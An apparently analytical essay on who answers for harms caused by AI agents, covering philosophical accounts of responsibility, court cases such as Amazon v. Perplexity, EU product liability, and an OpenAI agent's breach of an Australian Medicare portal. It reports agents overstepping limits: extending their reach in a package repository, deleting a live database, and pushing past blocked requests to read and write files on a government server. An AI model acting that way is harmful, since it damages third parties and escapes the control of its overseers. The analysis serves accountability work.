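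For Beaulieu and Kriegman, the deepest difference between living things and machines is that living things help to make, repair and change their own bodies, and can die if they fail. A machine works within limits that somebody else designed, and even a program that can modify itself can change only what its designers allow. Beaulieu and Kriegman argue that a program that never moves could be more truly embodied than a walking robot if it helped decide what it was and what it could do.

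By that standard, containing an agent well means deliberately keeping it disembodied. Claude Code blocks writes to its own settings from inside the sandbox so that the agent can't extend its own permissions. The agents that took over OpenAI's package repository extended their reach, and in that one respect they behaved more like living things than an agent that stays inside its sandbox.

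## Who answers for what an agent does

Philosophers usually hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had some control over it and knew, or should have known, what she was doing. With AI agents, control and knowledge are often split between different people. The people who set an agent's limits may not know what it is about to do, and the person watching it may see the problem too late to stop it.

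### Control and knowledge

Suppose the agent in the bug-fix task asks to run the tests, the developer clicks "approve", and the tests delete rows from a database her colleagues use. Five parties had some part in the loss.

| Party | What it controlled | What it could have known |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | The training, and the warnings it publishes | How often the model oversteps in tests, but not when it will do so |
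| The maker of the harness | The default rules, and what the prompt displays | That many users approve commands without reading them closely |
| The organization that deploys the agent | The credentials, the network and the database | That a test run could reach shared data |
| The user who clicked "approve" | This one command | What she had asked for, and as much of the effect as the prompt revealed |
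| The agent | Which command it requested | Whatever was in the files and messages it had read |

The user gave the final approval, so she is the easiest person to blame. But her employer had left shared data accessible to a test run, and could have discovered this by checking its settings. Ignorance excuses people only if they couldn't reasonably have avoided it, and by that standard the employer has the weaker excuse.

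The agent chose the command, but it has no money to pay for the damage and nothing to lose from punishment. Retraining might change the model's behavior, but the developer would do the retraining and pay for it.

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) divides responsibility differently, starting from a theory of systems whose parts each make their own decisions. Under its Downstream Principle, whoever receives something and could have refused it is responsible for accepting it. The model's provider is responsible for responding to a prompt, and the company that built the agent is responsible for acting on the response. The agent's owner has "ultimate" responsibility for the agent, and the user has final responsibility for using any of it. Burgess imagines that society might treat agents first as artifacts, then like minors, and only much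 later as responsible individuals.

Burgess's principle is useful for listing the points where somebody could have refused. It works less well as a rule for blame, because the power to refuse is of little use to someone who lacks the information to decide when to refuse. It also makes a server responsible for allowing a request it could have refused, which would put part of the blame for a break-in on the victim. Burgess limits this by requiring the agent's side to fix any problems it causes for third parties.

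### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that the usual reasons for holding people responsible for a machine don't apply to machines that learn. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine answers for it because its behaviour follows from its design, and the operator does because she knows how it behaves and chose to use it. But nobody can fully predict a machine that changes its own rules as it learns, and Matthias thought it would be unjust to blame people for behaviour they couldn't predict or control. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept harms for which nobody is responsible.

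Most language models don't learn during a task, but their developers can't predict each action either, so the argument applies to them too.

People can control whether an action is possible without predicting when an agent will try it. Nobody at Replit could have known when its agent would delete a customer's live database, but somebody had decided to give it a credential that allowed deletion. Setting permissions is a human choice, made in advance and usually with time to think.

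American courts have a rough test for choices like this, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < p × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, p is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. To take invented numbers, suppose a credential without delete permission costs $200 of an engineer's time, the chance of a serious deletion is 1 in 200 a year, and the loss would be $500,000. The expected loss is $2,500 a year, so the company should have paid the $200. It didn't need to know which command the agent would run.

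This reply closes most but not all of the gap. Nobody can estimate p very well for a kind of failure nobody has seen, such as an escape through an unknown flaw. Some harm also comes from permissions the task needs, as in Keeper's complaint. And a large company may divide the choice among so many people that each made only a small and defensible part of it.

### What counts as control

Clicking "approve" gives a person some control, but perhaps not enough to justify blame. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), argue that responsibility doesn't require the power to change the outcome. In one of their examples, a learner steers a car to the right. Her instructor has a second set of controls and would have turned the car right if she hadn't. The learner couldn't have made the car go anywhere else, but she did steer it. They call the control she exercised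 *guidance control*.

Guidance control requires that the process producing an action be the person's own and be moderately responsive to reasons. The first requirement means roughly that she accepts that others may fairly judge her for the results of the process. The second means that the process must let her recognise reasons for acting differently, including some moral ones, in a regular and understandable way, and must lead her to act on them in at least some situation.

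A user who reads each prompt and would refuse a bad one has guidance control over her approvals. By the fiftieth prompt, she may be clicking out of habit and would click the same way whatever the prompt displayed. Fischer and Ravizza trace responsibility in such cases back in time. A drunk driver can't respond properly to reasons at the wheel, for example, but he could when he decided to drink. Similarly, some responsibility traces back to the user if she chose a setting that asks about everything and then stopped reading, or to her employer if the employer imposed that setting.

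The agent comes closer to guidance control than one might expect. In Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 incident, only unmistakable evidence of a live target reliably made the model change course. The model responded poorly to reasons, but Fischer and Ravizza don't require much better. The agent more clearly fails their ownership requirement. A model can write "I take responsibility", but that is weak evidence that it sees itself as open to blame.

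Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven built on guidance control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). In the debate about autonomous weapons, many people had agreed that humans must keep "meaningful" control without agreeing on what the word required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two conditions:

- *Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
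- *Tracing* means that at least one person involved in the system's design or use understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires somebody to approve each action. An agent that works unattended in a well-built sandbox could be under meaningful human control if the engineer using it understands both the agent and the sandbox. The same agent might not be under such control even if it asked for approval of every command, because the person approving them might not understand what they do.

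Tracking is harder to apply when people disagree about what the system should do. An agent that buys something online can respond perfectly to the shopper's reasons while ignoring those of the shop, which may not want to deal with agents. To apply the account, somebody has to decide whose reasons are relevant, and American courts are now considering a version of that question.

### The moral crumple zone

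Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little real control. The operator then protects the reputations of the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard. The autopilot switched itself off after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand in such conditions, responded wrongly. Public accounts focused on their mistakes. Elish didn't dispute those mistakes, but argued that automation had weakened the skills the pilots needed and then returned control to them at the worst moment.

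The user who clicks "approve" is in a similar position. The harness handles the easy decisions and leaves her the ones it can't settle. If she approves a harmful command, she will likely get the blame, although the professional testers' results suggest that this arrangement fails with most people, not just careless ones.

Contracts can shift more responsibility to the user. Burgess observes that users accept terms of service with "half a thought", perhaps long before an accident, but still concludes that the terms transfer responsibility for safe use to them. Elish's argument is a good reason to resist that transfer unless the user also received the means to use the software safely, such as prompts that explain what an action will do.

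### Chatbots and the autonomy defence

Courts can make somebody pay without deciding who is morally to blame. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for travel after a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly said that travellers could claim the reduction after the trip, though a page it linked to gave the correct rule. When Air Canada refused the refund, Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

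In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

The tribunal rejected the idea that a company can treat its chatbot as a separate party. But the decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot had only given information, not booked or cancelled anything. The tribunal also based its decision on a lack of reasonable care, so it didn't decide whether a company would be liable if it had tested its chatbot thoroughly and the chatbot still made a mistake.

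California has ruled out a similar defence by statute. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Under AB 316, the injured person still has to prove the elements of their claim, such as negligence, and defendants can still dispute what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it, and how much of the fault was somebody else's. Although a company can't argue that its agent caused the harm on its own, it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, which is close to Matthias's argument. The statute also doesn't specify how to divide fault among the model's developer, a company that modified the model and a user who approved the action.

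### A user's permission and a platform's refusal

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon told Perplexity before and after the launch that the assistant wasn't allowed in its store. Amazon could have blocked the assistant if the browser had sent a label identifying it, but Perplexity chose not to have the browser send one. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under the main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and under a similar California law.

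On 9 March 2026, a district judge temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon's store. The judge relied on a case Facebook had won against Power Ventures, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Power had kept sending messages through its users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop. By that reasoning, Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well as the shopper's.

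The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled the order on 4 August. It was the first federal appeals court to rule on agents that act for users on other companies' sites, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*. The hacking law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Smith (2026) concluded for the court that "whoever" means a person or a company, and that the assistant is only a tool. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions from them, but only the browser on the user's own machine communicates with Amazon, so the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers.

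Smith also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity were breaking into Amazon, its customers might be guilty of helping it.

The court found that Amazon would probably fail to prove that Perplexity had accessed anything, so it did not decide the question of authorization, including whether a user's permission overrides a platform's refusal. It also left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the assistant's actions under other laws, such as negligence law, and whether a company that controlled its agent more closely would itself count as gaining access. The answer could be different for an agent that runs entirely on its maker's servers.

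The ruling also doesn't protect users from Amazon's terms of service. McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, is a guest post on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog. In a comment added to the post, Goldman asks where users stand if Perplexity isn't responsible. Amazon might bring claims against them instead. He worries that people could face serious legal risk if they don't check whether each site permits agents, but he also thinks a site owner's clearly stated wishes deserve some legal support. If Amazon did pursue its customers, they would be in Elish's crumple zone, held responsible for a system they had no part in designing.

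The dispute has continued since then:

- On 10 September, the appeals court left its ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.
- On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, on the ground that unauthorized agents violate the terms its customers accepted. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*.
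- On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.
- On 20 November, the district judge indicated that at least one claim, about actions by Perplexity's own employees, might be viable, according to Eslinger (2026), in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*.
- By 1 December, the judge had dismissed part of the amended case but let the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead, Eslinger (2026) wrote in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*.

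As of December 2026, no court has issued a final judgment on whether Perplexity may send its assistant into Amazon's store. Amazon can try to block the agent, but that is difficult if the agent doesn't identify itself.

### Defective software in the European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product, including AI systems and cloud software. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court judging this can consider the product's ability to learn after its release. The manufacturer also stays liable for later defects caused by updates or other things within its control.

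This avoids much of the argument about control and knowledge, because the injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone at the company knew of the danger. She still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume the defect or the causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that what she alleges is likely.

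Under the directive, individuals can claim compensation only for injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. Someone may have a claim if an agent erases their family photographs. The directive doesn't cover the company's loss of rows from its shared database in the bug-fix task, or purely financial losses such as an unwanted purchase.

Courts will have to decide how much safety people may expect from an agent whose maker openly warns that it makes mistakes. The directive also lets a manufacturer argue that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict that defence. The defence leaves a small part of Matthias's responsibility gap in place. The European Commission proposed a companion law on fault-based claims but withdrew it in 2025, so those claims still depend on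 national rules.

### The Medicare portal case

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had trained the model, deployed the agent and set the task itself, and nobody had clicked "approve".

The agent was researching public spending on medicine and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government later released to parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then tried Services Australia's Medicare portal. The portal blocked some of the agent's requests, but its access controls failed. The agent read parts of internal program files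 and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords, and Australian officials rated the impact low. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported.

| Date in 2026 | Who knew | Who could act |
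|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Nobody had noticed the breach | OpenAI could restrict the agent; Services Australia could secure the portal |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by this date | OpenAI could warn the agency |
| 10 September | OpenAI had emailed a public inbox for security tips, but the agency hadn't read the email | Services Australia could act once it read the message |
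| 15 September | The agency had confirmed the flaw | The agency took the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learned of the breach | Ministers could order an inquiry and tell the public |
| 6 October | The public had known since 24 September | Parliament could question OpenAI and change the law |

In June, OpenAI had most of the control. It had chosen to run an agent on the open internet without the usual safeguards, and its staff had noticed in May that other agents were exceeding their limits. It couldn't have predicted this particular break-in, but it had good reason to expect that something like it might happen. Services Australia was responsible for an old portal with a serious flaw, and it didn't detect the intrusion. Its failure made the breach possible but doesn't excuse OpenAI.

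People at OpenAI knew about the breach from August to September and could have reported it on any day, so there was no responsibility gap in that period. They waited at least 29 days, while the flaw remained open to anyone else who might find it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and so had written to technical counterparts, as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported. Both explanations make the delay understandable, but Kwon accepted that neither justified it.

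The government was responsible for some of the delay after 10 September. Services Australia read the email about 35 hours after it arrived, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken until September to notify anyone, but he also wanted the investigation to examine why the government's systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

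Kwon began his evidence with an apology. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time and notifies affected organizations even when it has only partial information. He said these changes had allowed OpenAI to report a later incident to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

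An apology to parliament does not settle legal liability. In October, the government was still considering whether the breach had broken Australian law. The federal offence of unauthorized access to restricted data requires a person to intend the access and know that it is unauthorized, which is hard to prove if the agent's operators learned of it only two months later. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, OpenAI would probably count as having accessed the portal, since it was using its own tool for its own purposes. But that ruling doesn't bind Australian courts, and access is only one part of the offence.

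The government released the internal documents on 23 November. Information Age reports that the breach has strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. The government has also considered compulsory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. A reporting deadline would address the clearest failure here, which is that OpenAI knew about the breach for four weeks before the agency did.

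### What records can establish

OpenAI could identify the June breach in August because it had kept records of its agents' runs. Services Australia then searched its own logs to check whether the agent had done anything OpenAI hadn't mentioned in its email. Two logs from separate organizations are much better evidence than one, since a fault or false entry in one is unlikely to appear in the other.

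Records of what agents do aren't yet reliable enough to use alone. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on tracing agents' actions and found that few reported logs that would reveal tampering. None of the benchmarks they catalogued tested the whole chain from an agent's sources to its actions.

A verified identity for each agent would connect an entry in a service's log to the company that runs the agent. But the service could also use that identity to refuse the agent, as Amazon wants to do. A company that expects a refusal has a commercial reason to leave its agent unlabelled, so voluntary identification may work worst where there is the most disagreement over whether to allow agents. Any rule that requires agents to identify themselves will also have to cover when a service may refuse them.

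A narrow, recorded grant makes some disputes easier to settle. If the developer's grant allowed the agent to push only to one new branch and the agent changed the main branch, the agent exceeded the grant and some check failed to stop it. If the grant allowed changes to both branches, investigators should ask who wrote it and why it was so broad.

But good records aren't enough to determine who is responsible. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, it was largely clear how data moved between the user's browser, Perplexity and Amazon, yet the district judge concluded that Perplexity had probably accessed Amazon's computers, and the appeals court concluded that the user had. The courts disagreed about the legal meaning of access, which can't be determined from a log. In the Medicare case, everybody agrees whose agent it was, but the legal consequences remain open.

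Logs can even make blame less fair. When the developer clicks "approve", the log records her name and the exact time. The decision to ship a vague prompt, or to put a shared database within reach of a test run, may have been made in a meeting a year earlier and never logged. An investigator who follows only the agent's records will tend to blame the user, who may have had the least control.

Organizations can reduce this bias by recording their own decisions as carefully as the agent's. For each agent, they should record who chose its permissions, who accepted the remaining risk, who has to stop it after an alert, and who has to tell outsiders if the agent harms them. At OpenAI, the job of telling outsiders went to technical staff, who emailed a public inbox.
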